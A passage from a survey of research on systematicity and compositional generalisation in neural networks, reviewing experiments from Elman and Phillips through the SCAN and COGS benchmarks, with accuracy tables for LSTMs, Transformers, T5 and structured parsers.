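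- Leaving the recurrent connections at their random starting values helped large networks. With 100 recurrent units and 42 words, the share was 89.0%.

A network of this last kind is an echo state network. Its recurrent layer holds a mixed record of the recent words, and training adjusts only the connections leading from that layer to the output. Frank attributes the results to overfitting, in which a network with enough adjustable weights can store the training examples one by one without generalising. Adding recurrent units improves a network's memory for the current sentence, but in an ordinary recurrent network it also adds many trainable weights. With *n* recurrent units and 42 words, the ordinary network has *n*² + 53*n* + 472 adjustable values, and the echo state network has 10*n* + 472. With 100 units, the totals are 15,772 and 1,472.

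Frank also built an echo state network with 1,530 recurrent units, which has as many adjustable values as the ordinary network with 100. It did not overfit, and 93.3% of its complex test sentences had positive scores throughout. The number of weights therefore can't be the full explanation, and it seems to matter which weights training can change. With 20 units, leaving the recurrent weights untrained made performance worse. Only 28.1% of sentences had positive scores throughout, compared with 61.7% for the ordinary network.

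The vocabulary result is also hard to interpret. Frank kept the number of sentences presented in each round of training constant, so networks with more words didn't get more practice. But they saw far more different sentences, 25,500 instead of 288, and either the words or the sentences could have helped. Still, the best networks had average scores between 0.96 and 0.98 on the three templates, after training on about 0.4% of the possible sentences. This makes it hard to maintain that recurrent networks in general lack weak systematicity.

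### "A lilac is a ..."

Strong systematicity requires a network to use a word in a position where it has never seen that word. Van der Velde and colleagues report that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus tested this in 1998 with two sentence frames. One was "the bee sniffs the X", where X could be "rose", "lily", "tulip" or "lilac". The other was "a Y is a Y", where Y could be any of these flowers except "lilac". A simple recurrent network learned all the sentences, but after "a lilac is a" it did not predict "lilac". Marcus concluded that such networks "cannot generalize outside the training space".

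Jeff Elman, who had introduced the simple recurrent network, replied in *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure* that this phrase has two meanings, one of which concerns new features. Marcus's networks used local codes, in which each word has its own unit, so every word is a separate dimension of the input. A network can't respond sensibly along a dimension it never had to use in training. Elman compares this to cats raised without seeing horizontal stripes, which fail to develop neurons that respond to horizontal edges, and finds neither case troubling. The comparison suits "lilac" less well than it would suit a word absent from training, because "lilac" had occurred in the other frame.

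Elman tested the other meaning, familiar words in new positions, with a simulation. He trained a network on 1,000 random sentences from a language with 1,030 possible sentences, and "boy" was never a direct object in the training set. Early in training, the network predicted words for other people after "the girl talks to", but not "boy". After 10,000 training steps, it predicted "boy" as well. Elman attributes this to the many contexts that "boy" shares with the other words for humans. For example, it can be the subject of "eat" and "give", but not of "terrify", which takes only animals as subjects in this language. The network therefore came to represent "boy" much like "girl" and "Bob", which can be objects, and so it treated "boy" as a possible object too.

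With further training on the same sentences, the network stopped predicting "boy" as an object. Elman regards this as sensible, because if a common word never appears in some position, its absence is probably not an accident. But whether this network counts as strongly systematic then depends on when the experimenter stops training.

Elman's result also doesn't answer Marcus's test directly. To predict "boy" after "talks to", a network only needs to group "boy" with other words for people. To complete "a lilac is a" with "lilac", it would need to repeat the second word, and grouping "lilac" with other words for flowers isn't enough for that.

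### Why one position may not help another

Phillips, in *Are feedforward and recurrent networks systematic?*, gives a reason to expect networks to fail when a familiar word appears in a new position. A feedforward network, which has no recurrent connections, can be trained to reproduce ordered pairs such as (John, Mary), with one output unit for each name in each position. If Mary never comes second in training, the correct value for the unit "Mary, second" is always zero, so no training example contains information about what should switch that unit on. The network gets plenty of training on "Mary, first", but that trains different connections.

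This problem might disappear in a recurrent network that reads and writes one name at a time, because it uses the same units for both positions. Phillips trained such networks on pairs made from five names, one of which never came second. The networks reproduced that name in second position 76% of the time after 50 training pairs and every time after 200.

But when the task was to answer a question about the pair, asking for either its first or its second member, the networks failed. Ten networks with 20 hidden units (units between input and output) all learned the training examples perfectly, and none ever gave the withheld name as the second member. To see why, suppose that a single unit has to decide whether the answer is "Mary". Let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be what the two questions contribute to its input, let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be what a pair contributes when Mary is first or second, and let *θ* be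 the threshold above which the unit responds. It should respond only when the question matches Mary's position:

$$
\begin{aligned}
q_1+m_1&>\theta, & q_1+m_2&<\theta,\\
q_2+m_1&<\theta, & q_2+m_2&>\theta.
\end{aligned}
$$

The two inequalities on the left imply *q*₁ > *q*₂, and the two on the right imply *q*₂ > *q*₁. No single unit can meet all four conditions, so the network needs at least two hidden units, one for each match between question and position. If Mary never comes second, the training examples don't show what the network should output when the second match occurs.

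The argument applies to networks with local codes. If "Mary" and "John" had similar codes from the start, what a network learned about one would partly carry over to the other, but Phillips wants an explanation of where the similarity comes from. Elman's simulation suggests an explanation, since its network developed similar internal representations from local codes. However, that network only had to produce a plausible kind of word, whereas Phillips's question task requires the one correct name.

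### Networks built for the purpose

A designer can avoid the problem by making all positions share connections. The network in Phillips, *Strong Systematicity within Connectionism*, does this with a memory based on tensor products. It encodes each word with the same weights wherever the word occurs, and learns separate vectors for the positions. The network reads a sentence such as "John loves Mary" and answers a question such as "Who is loved?". Phillips trained it on 20 random examples, using five names and three verbs. When no name appeared as both agent and patient in training, it correctly answered 92% of the questions about names in new positions. When three or more of the five names appeared in both roles, it answered all of them correctly. It also accepted nouns in place of verbs, which Phillips took as a sign that it was too systematic.

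Hadley and Hayward (1995), in *Strong Semantic Systematicity from Unsupervised Connectionist Learning*, objected that this network could not process embedded sentences, a requirement of the later definition. Their own network could, and it also assigned meanings to sentences. It had ready-made sites for an agent, an action and a patient, and nodes that could bind any object concept to the agent or patient site. It learned which word went with which concept, and in what order to fill the sites, by strengthening connections between units that were active together.

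Hadley and Hayward trained a network 100 times, each time on a different set of sentences. It needed about 1,000 sentences per run, and only 4 of the 12 nouns appeared as both subject and object in training. They then tested it on 6,006 sentences. More than 2,000 of these had a noun in a new position, and some had relative clauses nested three deep, although the training sentences had at most one level. The network interpreted every test sentence correctly in all 100 runs.

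The result is perfect at the strong level, but much of it is due to the network's design. Once the network has learned to map the word "Mary" to Mary, the binding nodes can attach Mary to the patient site as easily as to the agent site, regardless of which roles Mary filled in training. Hadley and Hayward acknowledge this, and describe their model as a synthesis of connectionist methods with a classical insight, not as a refutation of Fodor and Pylyshyn.

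### Standard networks with the roles reversed

Brakel and Frank (2009), in *Strong systematicity in sentence processing by simple recurrent networks*, argue that a convincing demonstration of systematicity should not use an architecture or word codes developed to produce systematic behaviour. Frank (2006), in *Strong Systematicity in Sentence Processing by an Echo State Network*, came close to this standard. The experiment used a language of 30 words in which the nouns stood for females, males or animals. In training, female nouns were always subjects and male nouns were always objects, while animal nouns could be either. The test sentences reversed the roles of males and females and left out the animals, as in "boy that likes girls sees woman". There were 400 test sentences of each of four types, all containing a relative clause.

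Frank adapted the earlier score to this test. The baseline is now a hypothetical network that has learned the training sentences perfectly and predicts from the longest run of recent words that also occurred in training. No training sentence began with "boys", so when a test sentence does, the network can use only the word itself. Male nouns ended the sentence half of the time in training, so the network assigns a probability of 0.5 to the sentence ending after one word.

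The ten echo state networks rarely made this mistake. Their average score was positive at every word of all four sentence types, and only 0.38% of the individual scores were negative. They did worst where they had to predict a verb after both a singular and a plural noun, with average scores below 0.6. In "boys that man likes see girl", for example, "see" must be plural to agree with "boys", although "man" is closer.

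The score adds up the activation on all grammatical next words, so a network can get full marks after a verb by predicting only male and animal nouns, without ever predicting "girl" as an object. The test therefore shows that the networks can continue properly after reading a word in a new position, but not that they predict the word there. Phillips had made a similar objection to a test by Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater, in which a network correctly predicted what follows "Mary says that John and boy" but barely predicted "boy" itself.

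Brakel and Frank ran a similar experiment with ordinary simple recurrent networks. Their language had 26 words, including three female, three male and six animal nouns, with the same restrictions in training. They trained ten networks on 25,000 sentences and tested them on 10,800 with the roles reversed. The score was the cosine between the network's predicted probabilities for the next word and the true ones, which is 1 when the two distributions are identical and 0 when they don't overlap. A network that never predicts a female object loses only a little on this measure. Given the probabilities in their grammar, a network that predicted objects exactly as often as they occurred in training would still score about 0.77 at the object position.

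Brakel and Frank also used a stricter baseline. They compared the networks with Markov models, which predict the next word from a fixed number of preceding words, and at each point used whichever Markov model came closest to the true probabilities. The networks averaged 0.906 on the test sentences, compared with 0.792 for the baseline, and even the worst of the ten networks scored 0.856. The baseline did clearly better than the networks at one point, after "boys that like girls", where the next word must be a verb, but only because female nouns were subjects in training and so often came just before a verb.

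To find out how the networks did it, Brakel and Frank examined the input weights of the best one. The weights for all the nouns formed one cluster, with little sign of a division by gender, even though male and female nouns had never shared a role. The animal nouns may have caused this. They were used like female nouns in some training sentences and like male nouns in others, so training may have made the weights for both kinds more like those for animal nouns, and therefore more like each other. Brakel and Frank predict that, if so, adding animal nouns should improve performance, but they did not test this.

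This partly answers Phillips's argument, because the network began with local codes and derived the similarity between nouns from the training sentences. But the task, unlike Phillips's questions, didn't require the network to recover a particular noun from a new position.

### From miniature languages to real text

All of these experiments used languages with a few dozen words at most. Frank, in *Getting real about systematicity*, complains that research on both sides of the debate, including his own earlier work, relied on hand-made miniature languages, and that nobody had shown symbolic systems to be more systematic than networks in practice. He therefore compared a symbolic system with a network on ordinary English.

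Frank compared a recurrent network with a symbolic model, a probabilistic phrase-structure grammar. This is a set of rules such as "a noun phrase can consist of a determiner and a noun", each with a probability. He trained both models on the same 702,412 sentences from the British National Corpus, with a vocabulary of 7,754 words. The grammar also received each sentence's syntactic tree, produced by an automatic parser. Frank measured how much probability each model gave to the actual next word in 361 sentences from three novels. He also tested the models on scrambled versions of these sentences, made by swapping random pairs of words up to nine times. He reasoned that a systematic model should do well on the correct sentences and badly on the scrambled ones.

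The grammar did slightly better on the correct sentences, and its predictions deteriorated faster as the scrambling increased, so by this standard it was more systematic than the network. But the difference was small, and neither model failed completely when the sentences became ungrammatical. Their predictions were also very similar, with a correlation of about 0.9 even on heavily scrambled sentences. Frank argues that this poses a dilemma for the symbolic side, because if the grammar is systematic by virtue of being a symbol system, the network must be nearly systematic too, and if the network is not systematic, the grammar hardly is either. In related studies, the network's predictions also matched human reading times better than the grammar's did. He concludes that "when facing reality, systematicity is not something worth worrying about".

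The comparison supports only the narrower conclusion that the two models perform about equally well on ordinary text. An average over some 5,000 words from novels mostly reflects common words in common positions, and can hide a large difference on the occasional word in a position it never occupied in training. As Frank points out, the grammar puts "John" and "Mary" in the same category, so once it has learned from "John loves Mary" it must also allow "Mary loves John". The network's design does not guarantee this, and a sample of sentences from novels is unlikely to show whether the network has learned it.

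## New verbs and new phrases in the SCAN commands

In 2018, Lake and Baroni used their SCAN commands to test networks on words in positions where those words had never appeared in training. They tested much larger networks than those of the 1990s, including the kinds of recurrent network that then dominated machine translation. Over the next two years, other researchers disputed what the networks' failures meant and built networks that avoided some of them.

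### How SCAN builds and translates commands

SCAN has four verbs: "walk", "look", "run" and "jump". Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018), in *Rearranging the Familiar*, sort the phrases that include a direction into 12 templates. Six of these have a slot for a verb, and the other six have the fixed word "turn" in its place. These are the templates for "left":

| Template | With "jump" in the slot | With "turn" |
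|---|---|---|
| ... left | LTURN JUMP | LTURN |
| ... opposite left | LTURN LTURN JUMP | LTURN LTURN |
| ... around left | LTURN JUMP, four times | LTURN, four times |

The templates for "right" are the same, with RTURN in place of LTURN. The six templates with a slot each take four verbs, which gives 24 phrases. The six with "turn" give one phrase each, and the four bare verbs bring the total to 34. Each phrase can stand alone or be followed by "twice" or "thrice", which makes 102 phrases. A command is one of these 102 or two of them joined by "and" or "after", so there are 102 + 2 × 102² = 20,910 commands.

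The command "jump around left twice after walk opposite right" translates as follows:

1. "After" reverses the order of its two halves, so the actions for "walk opposite right" come first.
2. "Walk opposite right" means two right turns and then the verb: RTURN RTURN WALK.
3. "Jump around left" means a left turn and a jump, four times over, which is eight actions.
4. "Twice" repeats those eight actions, giving 16.
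5. The full translation is RTURN RTURN WALK followed by the 16 actions, 19 in all.

The rule for "twice" is the same for every verb. A learner with this rule could translate "jump twice" as soon as it learned that "jump" means JUMP.

### Lake and Baroni's four splits

Lake and Baroni tried 180 network designs on each split, with five runs per design. The designs were simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs (a simpler relative of the LSTM), in several sizes, with and without attention. Each run consisted of 100,000 presentations of a command with its translation. The table shows the average accuracy of the best design for each split.

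| Split | Different commands in training | Commands in the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 16,728 | 4,182 | 99.8% |
| Longer outputs | 16,990 | 3,920 | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" only by itself | 19,702 | 1,208 | 90.3% |
| "Jump" only by itself | 13,204 | 7,706 | 1.2% |

The random split was easy even with little training data. The best design overall, an LSTM with two layers of 200 units, got about 54% of new commands right after training on 2% of all commands, and about 93% after training on 4%.

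In the longer-output split, the training commands take up to 22 actions and the test commands take 24 to 48. Some errors came from stopping at the wrong point. When Lake and Baroni forced the best network to produce the right number of actions, its accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%. It still got only 23% of the 48-action commands right, compared with 96% of the 24-action commands.

Like the dog split, the "jump" split withholds a familiar word from most of its positions. The training set contains "jump" only as a complete command, along with longer commands that use the other verbs, such as "walk twice" and "run around left". The test set contains every longer command with "jump". To make sure the networks learned the single command well, Lake and Baroni repeated it until it made up about 10% of all training presentations. They treated "turn left" the same way in the other split, but the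 result was very different.

Lake and Baroni attribute the difference to the outputs. The action LTURN occurs throughout the training set, because "walk left" and "look around left" also require it, so a network is trained to produce LTURN before and after other actions. JUMP occurs only as the complete output for "jump". Unlike "boy" in Elman's simulation, "jump" shares only one context with the other words of its kind. Lake and Baroni used cosine similarity to compare the LSTM's internal states after different commands. The nearest command to "run" was "look", at 0.73, while the nearest to "jump" was "run", at only 0.15.

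Even the success with "turn left" looks odd. In a typical run, the overall-best network made 45 errors, all on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to something else. It translated "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left", although almost anyone who understood the longer command would also understand the shorter one.

Lake and Baroni concede that the "jump" split may not give a learner enough evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. The training set does provide some evidence, because the only other one-word commands are the other three verbs. But three verbs are few examples of a category, and Moisio and colleagues later varied the number by adding up to 90 nonsense verbs.

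### Well-known words in a new phrase

To pass the "jump" split, a network must work out from a single context how "jump" behaves and combine it with words such as "twice". It could fail for lack of either ability. Loula and colleagues attribute the failure on "jump" mostly to the difficulty of learning a new word quickly, so they designed splits in which every word is common in training and only a combination is missing.

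They used Lake and Baroni's overall-best LSTM and withheld four kinds of phrase, one at a time:

| Withheld from training | Examples of what stays in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "jump around right" | "jump around left", "walk around right" | 98.43% |
| any verb + "right" | "jump left", "walk around right" | 23.49% |
| any verb + "opposite right" | "jump opposite left", "walk right" | 47.62% |
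| any verb + "around right" | "jump around left", "walk right" | 2.46% |

The first test had 1,173 commands, and each of the others had 4,476. Loula and colleagues left out the matching commands with "turn", such as "turn around right", because "turn" follows a different pattern from the verbs and including it lowered the scores.

For "jump around right", the network only has to put a new filler into a template it has seen with three others, and it does so almost perfectly. For "around right" with any verb, it has to infer that "around right" relates to "around left" as "right" relates to "left". It scores 2.46% on this test, and slow word learning can't explain the failure because every word in the test is common in training. The "right" condition is perhaps the most surprising, since the missing phrases are among the shortest. A network trained on "run left" and "run opposite right" still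 failed on "run right".

"Opposite right" may have been easier than "around right" because it requires one verb action instead of four. Loula and colleagues suggest that memory plays a part. The scores also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of almost 18 points for "opposite right", so the exact ranking of the conditions deserves little weight.

Another experiment always tested on "jump around right" and varied how many other verbs appeared with "around right" in training. The network failed when there were none but was close to perfect with one ("look"), and using two or three verbs added little. So the network readily transfers a phrase from one verb to another, but it doesn't put "around" and "right" together unless it has seen them together.

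One filler adds about 1,100 different commands to the training set. Loula and colleagues also tried adding fewer, from a single random command with "look around right" up to 1,024. Accuracy on "jump around right" rose gradually, reaching about 70% with 64 added commands and peaking with 512.

### What a gradual climb shows

Loula and colleagues take this steady improvement as evidence that the network did not learn a rule. A learner with rules for "around" and "right" would need no examples of "around right". A learner without those rules that discovered one for "around right" should then be able to apply it everywhere. The steady improvement suggests that the network was "accumulating evidence for some specific cases".

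One problem with this inference is that the scores are averages over five runs. An average of 70% could come from five networks that each get 70% of the commands right, or from three that get every command right and two that get a quarter right. The second pattern would fit the sudden discovery of a rule in some of the runs, but we can't tell from the average which pattern occurred.

The amount of training is another problem, because the total number of presentations stayed at 100,000. Without any "around right" commands, the training set has 15,225 commands, so each one is presented six or seven times. The 64 added commands account for only about 420 presentations. Since training changes the weights in small steps, it could end while the network is still learning a rule.

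Lake and Baroni's follow-up to the "jump" split partly controls for the amount of practice. They added longer commands with "jump" to the training set but kept "jump" commands at 10% of all presentations, however many different ones there were. Accuracy was 38.3% with 8 added commands, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. The number of different examples therefore matters even when the amount of practice is constant, which supports Loula and colleagues. However, this experiment tests learning a new word as well as combining words.

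How quickly accuracy rises with added commands also depends on the network and how it is trained. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, repeated the experiment with attention and a validation set, which is training data held back to decide when to stop training. With one added "jump" command, their GRU got 58% of the test right, compared with the 0.1% they report for Lake and Baroni's network. With 16, it got 98%. Russin and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics*, used a network that processes word meanings separately from word order. It got 99.997% with two added commands.

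A gradual rise in accuracy is weak evidence about what a network has learned by the end. It mainly shows that the network, trained this way, doesn't learn the rule easily. The pattern of errors is better evidence. After training without "around right", Loula and colleagues' network translated "jump right after walk around right" correctly, but on "walk around right" by itself it replaced one of the four right turns with a left turn. A single rule for "around right" would produce the same actions for the phrase in both commands.

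### Networks with a better record

Dessì and Baroni (2019), in *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs*, tested a convolutional network, which processes words through a sliding window instead of one at a time. It got 69.2% on the "jump" split and 56.7% on "around right", far above the LSTM on both. Those scores come from the best of about 2,500 configurations for each split. A single configuration that did well overall got 60.7% and 53.3%. On outputs longer than those in training, the network got almost nothing right, because it learned a separate code for each position in the sequence and had no trained codes for the later positions.

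Dessì and Baroni found that the network's errors were spread fairly evenly over the command words. If it had learned the rule for "twice" but not the one for "thrice", its errors should have been concentrated in commands with "thrice". The network translated "jump left after walk" correctly but left out the jump in "jump left after run". They concluded that it had generalised considerably without anything like a set of rules. This complicates the original argument, in which a network either has the rules or relies on superficial patterns that shouldn't carry over to "jump".

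Instead of hoping that a network will learn that verbs are interchangeable, a designer can build this in. Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Permutation Equivariant Models for Compositional Generalization in Language*, did so using equivariance, a notion from the mathematics of symmetry. Let *g* be the operation that swaps "walk" with "jump" in a command, and WALK with JUMP in a sequence of actions. A network *f* is equivariant to *g* if, for every command *x*,

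$$f(g\cdot x)=g\cdot f(x).$$

Suppose that the network has learned to translate "walk twice" as WALK WALK. Then

$$f(\text{jump twice})=f(g\cdot\text{walk twice})=g\cdot f(\text{walk twice})=g\cdot(\text{WALK WALK})=\text{JUMP JUMP}.$$

The network doesn't need "jump twice" in its training data, because the equation determines the correct output. Swapping "left" and "right" likewise determines the output for "around right". Gordon and colleagues' network scored 99.1% on the "jump" split and 92.0% on "around right". But swapping words can't turn a short command into a longer one, and the network scored only 15.9% on longer outputs.

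This is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for, since in such a network the ability to handle "walk twice" guarantees the ability to handle "jump twice". But Fodor and McLaughlin's objection to Smolensky also applies. The designer has to specify which words are interchangeable and could just as easily have chosen other pairs, so the architecture doesn't explain why these particular abilities come together, only why abilities come together once the pairs are specified.

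### Passing without composing

Bastings and colleagues argued instead that SCAN is too easy to pass. A decoder normally receives its own previous output at each step so that it can take account of what it has already produced, but in SCAN it hardly needs this information. Once it has found the right part of the command, it can work through that part by simple counting and then move on to the next.

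They tested this by cutting the connections that carry the previous output back into the decoder. A GRU without them still got 100% on the random split, and its accuracy on "turn left" rose from 59.1% to 90.8%. Bastings and colleagues then reversed the task in a version called NACS, where the network reads the actions and has to write a command that would produce them. Four left turns, for example, could be "turn around left" or "turn opposite left twice", and the network has to keep track of which one it has started to finish the command correctly. On a random split of NACS, the intact GRU got 99.8% and the one with the cut connections got 51.2%.

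The objection casts more doubt on the successes on SCAN than on the failures. A perfect score on the random split doesn't show that a network can handle a task in which each output depends on earlier ones. A score near zero on the "jump" split still needs explaining, and the GRUs also got 0% on the reversed task, NACS, when they had seen "jump" only by itself. Removing the connections helped on the "jump" split of SCAN only when the training set included some longer "jump" commands. With eight of them, the GRU got 99.0% without the connections and 88.0% with them.

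### What later work changed

The early results came from different networks tested on different splits. *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (Furrer, van Zee and colleagues, 2020) collected these results and added new ones for Transformers, including versions of T5, which Google had pretrained on a large body of ordinary text. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Network | "jump" | "right" | "opposite right" | "around right" | Longer outputs |
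|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.1 | 23.5 | 47.6 | 2.5 | 13.8 |
| Transformer | 1.0 | 92.0 | 3.0 | 53.3 | 0.0 |
| Small T5, not pretrained | 1.4 | 44.6 | 30.5 | 5.3 | 19.4 |
| Small T5, pretrained | 84.1 | 88.7 | 58.2 | 31.8 | 10.9 |
| Largest T5, pretrained | 98.3 | 91.1 | 99.1 | 49.2 | 2.0 |

The Transformer nearly reverses the LSTM's results on Loula and colleagues' conditions. It does best on "right", where the LSTM was mediocre, and worst on "opposite right", where the LSTM did best. Which condition is harder therefore depends on the architecture, and a ranking of architectures based on one split won't hold for the next.

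The two small T5 models have the same architecture, so comparing them isolates the effect of pretraining. Pretraining adds 83 points on the "jump" split but only about 27 on "around right". Furrer and colleagues suggest that pretraining mainly gives similar words similar internal representations, which the LSTM lacked for "jump". This supports the view that the "jump" split is largely a test of word learning, and that combining known words is a separate difficulty.

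Networks designed for SCAN did not do well on other tests. *Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions* (Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that got 98.8% on the "jump" split by translating single words separately from processing the structure of the command. Furrer and colleagues tested it on CFQ, which requires a model to turn questions into database queries. It got 7.1%, compared with 17.8% for an ordinary Transformer. Two systems from 2020 got 100% on "jump", "around right" and longer outputs. But one extracts expressions with variables from the commands, and the other reconstructs a symbolic grammar, so a defender of Fodor and Pylyshyn could count both as networks that run a symbolic system.

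The longer-output split tests both longer outputs and a combination of words that is absent from training. A verb with "around" and "thrice", as in "jump around left thrice", requires 24 actions, while training commands require at most 22. This combination appears in 3,144 of the 3,920 test commands. A network that got all the other commands right and none of these would score 19.8%, close to Lake and Baroni's best result.

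Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, separated the effect of output length from that of the missing combination by moving the length limit. They also had the Transformer represent word order by the distance between positions, instead of the usual method of giving each position its own code. With the original limit of 22 actions, this change raised accuracy from 0% to 20%. With a limit of 26, which puts 712 commands with "around" and "thrice" into the training set, a version that reuses the same weights in every layer got 100%. Producing longer sequences was therefore largely a problem of how the network encoded positions. The 20% at the original limit suggests that the missing combination remained a problem, much as "around right" was for the LSTM.

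Some of the original failures persist in recent work. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) trained small two-layer Transformers on the "jump" split with four schedules for weight decay, a technique that keeps weights small. All four scored zero. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) further trained two language models from 2024, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on SCAN. After training to imitate correct translations, the models scored 12% and 18% on longer outputs. Adding a stage that rewarded the model for its complete answer raised this to at most 23%. On "turn left" these models scored between 69% and 79%, less than the 99.6% that Furrer and colleagues report for a Transformer trained on SCAN alone.

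## Known words and known structures in new roles: COGS and SLOG

On SCAN, using a new word in a known phrase and using known words in a new phrase seemed to be separate difficulties. COGS, Kim and Linzen's test built from a small grammar of English, makes a similar division with subjects, objects and clauses. Two of its cases illustrate it:

- In training, "hedgehog" appears once, as a subject ("A hedgehog ate the cake"). In the test it is an object ("The baby liked the hedgehog"). This is lexical generalisation, which means using a known word in a role it did not have in training.
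- In training, a noun with a prepositional phrase is always an object ("Noah ate the cake on the plate"). In the test it is a subject ("The cake on the table burned"). This is structural generalisation, which means using a known phrase structure in a role it did not have in training, whatever words fill it.

*Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes the lexical cases as learning to fill fixed templates. The network was trained on the template of "The baby liked the hedgehog" and only has to handle a new filler. But no training sentence has the template of "The cake on the table burned". The lexical cases still include a test of strong systematicity, because some sentences put the noun in an embedded clause, as in "A girl said that Emma called the hedgehog".

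### From a sentence to its logical form

For "Noah ate the cake on the plate" the target logical form is

`*cake(x_3); *plate(x_6); eat.agent(x_1, Noah) AND eat.theme(x_1, x_3) AND cake.nmod.on(x_3, x_6)`

The numbers are word positions counted from zero, so `x_3` belongs to "cake". The parts have these meanings:

- `*cake(x_3)` and `*plate(x_6)` introduce the cake and the plate. The star stands for "the", and starred terms come first.
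- `eat.agent(x_1, Noah)` means that `x_1` is an eating event and Noah does the eating. Names have no variable.
- `eat.theme(x_1, x_3)` means that the cake is the theme of this event, the thing that it happens to.
- `cake.nmod.on(x_3, x_6)` means that the cake is on the plate. The label `nmod` is short for "nominal modifier", a phrase that modifies a noun.

The terms after the starred ones follow the order of their numbers. The logical form of "The cake on the table burned" therefore starts with `*cake(x_1)` and `*table(x_4)`, followed by the modifier's term, `cake.nmod.on(x_1, x_4)`, and then the verb's term, `burn.theme(x_5, x_1)`. In the training set, no modified noun has the number 1, as "cake" does here, and no modifier's term comes before the verb's.

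### Kim and Linzen's results

The training set has 24,155 examples. Kim and Linzen tested networks on 3,000 new sentences of familiar types and on 1,000 sentences for each of 21 new cases. Eighteen cases are lexical. The other three are structural and cover modified subjects, clauses nested inside clauses ("Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced"), and prepositional phrases nested inside prepositional phrases ("the ball in the bottle on the table on the floor"). Test sentences in the two nesting cases have 3 to 12 levels of nesting, while training sentences have at most two.

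The networks were a Transformer and two LSTMs, one of which reads the sentence in both directions. The table gives their average accuracy in per cent over five runs.

| Test sentences | Transformer | LSTM | Two-way LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar types | 96 | 99 | 99 |
| "hedgehog", subject to object | 31 | 18 | 5 |
| "cockroach", object to subject | 87 | 51 | 28 |
| Active verb to passive | 99 | 48 | 45 |
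| Modified noun, object to subject | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deeper nested clauses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deeper nested prepositional phrases | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| All 21 cases | 35 | 32 | 16 |

The lexical scores are low partly because the training set had only one example for each such word. With 100 examples for each, accuracy on "hedgehog" rose to between 86% and 93%. The extra examples didn't help with the structural cases, because those don't depend on any particular word. A Transformer with almost five times as many weights was no better on average.

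The lexical scores also vary in ways that have little to do with grammar. The Transformer got 87% when "cockroach" moved from object to subject, but 45% when the name "Charlie" did. The passive may have been easy because the logical form of "The book was seen by Emma" begins with that of "The book was seen", so training included a lot of relevant practice.

Training choices had a large effect too. Kim and Linzen stopped training when the network's error on familiar sentence types had not improved for five checks in a row. Csordás and colleagues removed this rule from the original code, and the Transformer's accuracy on the new cases rose from 35% to 65%. With further changes, such as a different scaling of the numbers that represent words and positions, it reached 81%. These differences did not show in accuracy on familiar sentence types, where three scaling methods all reached 100% but scored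 between 62% and 80% on the new cases.

The 81% came entirely from lexical cases, however. Yao and Koller (2022) report in *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models* that the improved Transformer scored 95% on the lexical cases and zero on all three structural ones. A network that got every lexical case right and every structural case wrong would score 18/21, or 85.7%.

This gap is odd because "hedgehog" and "the cake on the plate" require much the same inference. Maeda, Seiller and Oseki (2026), in *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework*, examined the COGS data without training a network. They described each word's place in a sentence by its chain of grammatical relations to the main verb, and asked which test sentences would follow from the training set if certain places counted as the same. With no places merged,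 none of the "hedgehog" sentences followed, and only 2.5% of those with modified subjects did. When they kept only the last relation in each chain and treated agents, themes and recipients as one category, at least 99.8% of the "hedgehog" sentences followed, and 92.0% of those with modified subjects. Maeda and colleagues chose these categories themselves, so the result doesn't show that a network could discover them. But a learner that had the general category would need little else to handle either case.

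### Yao and Koller's argument about architecture

Yao and Koller attribute the gap to sequence-to-sequence models as a class. They fine-tuned two such models, BART and T5, and compared them with parsers designed around grammatical structure. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| System | Modified subjects | Nested clauses | Nested prepositional phrases | 18 lexical cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
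| BART | 0 | 0 | 12 | 91 |
| T5 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 97 |
| LeAR (structured) | 93 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| AM parser (structured) | 78 | 100 | 99 | 100 |

Length can't explain the zeros in the column for sentences with modified subjects, because those sentences are no longer than the training sentences. It could explain errors on deeply nested sentences, which are longer than anything in training, because these models are known to do poorly on longer sentences.

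To test whether the logical forms caused the failures, Yao and Koller replaced them with simpler targets, the sentence's syntactic tree in one version and each word's part of speech in another. BART and T5 still scored between 0% and 5% on modified subjects. A table that gives each word its most frequent part of speech in training scored 92%.

T5 produced eleven labels for the nine-word sentence "The baby on a tray in the house screamed". It labelled "on" as a verb, then continued as if "a tray" were the object and two prepositional phrases followed. In training, a preposition never comes directly after a subject noun, and T5 followed this pattern even though it had seen "on" many times.

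Yao and Koller then looked for where BART loses the information. They trained a small classifier to work out who did what from the output of BART's encoder. When its training data included 60% of the test sentences, the classifier got 82% of the remaining modified-subject sentences completely right, compared with 25% when random numbers replaced the encoder's output. They conclude that the encoder represents the structure but the decoder doesn't learn to use it. BART still scored zero on modified subjects when it was given the correct syntactic tree as input.

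But the classifier also scored zero when it was trained only on the original training sentences. A learner can therefore decode the encoder's representations of modified subjects after training on examples of them, but not after training on modified objects alone. This makes it hard to attribute the failure entirely to the decoder.

The models did much better when the task was to answer questions in English. To answer "What was burned?" about "The cake on the table burned", T5 only has to copy "The cake on the table". It got 100% on modified subjects and at least 95% on both kinds of nesting. As Yao and Koller point out, a model could pass by copying everything to the left of the verb.

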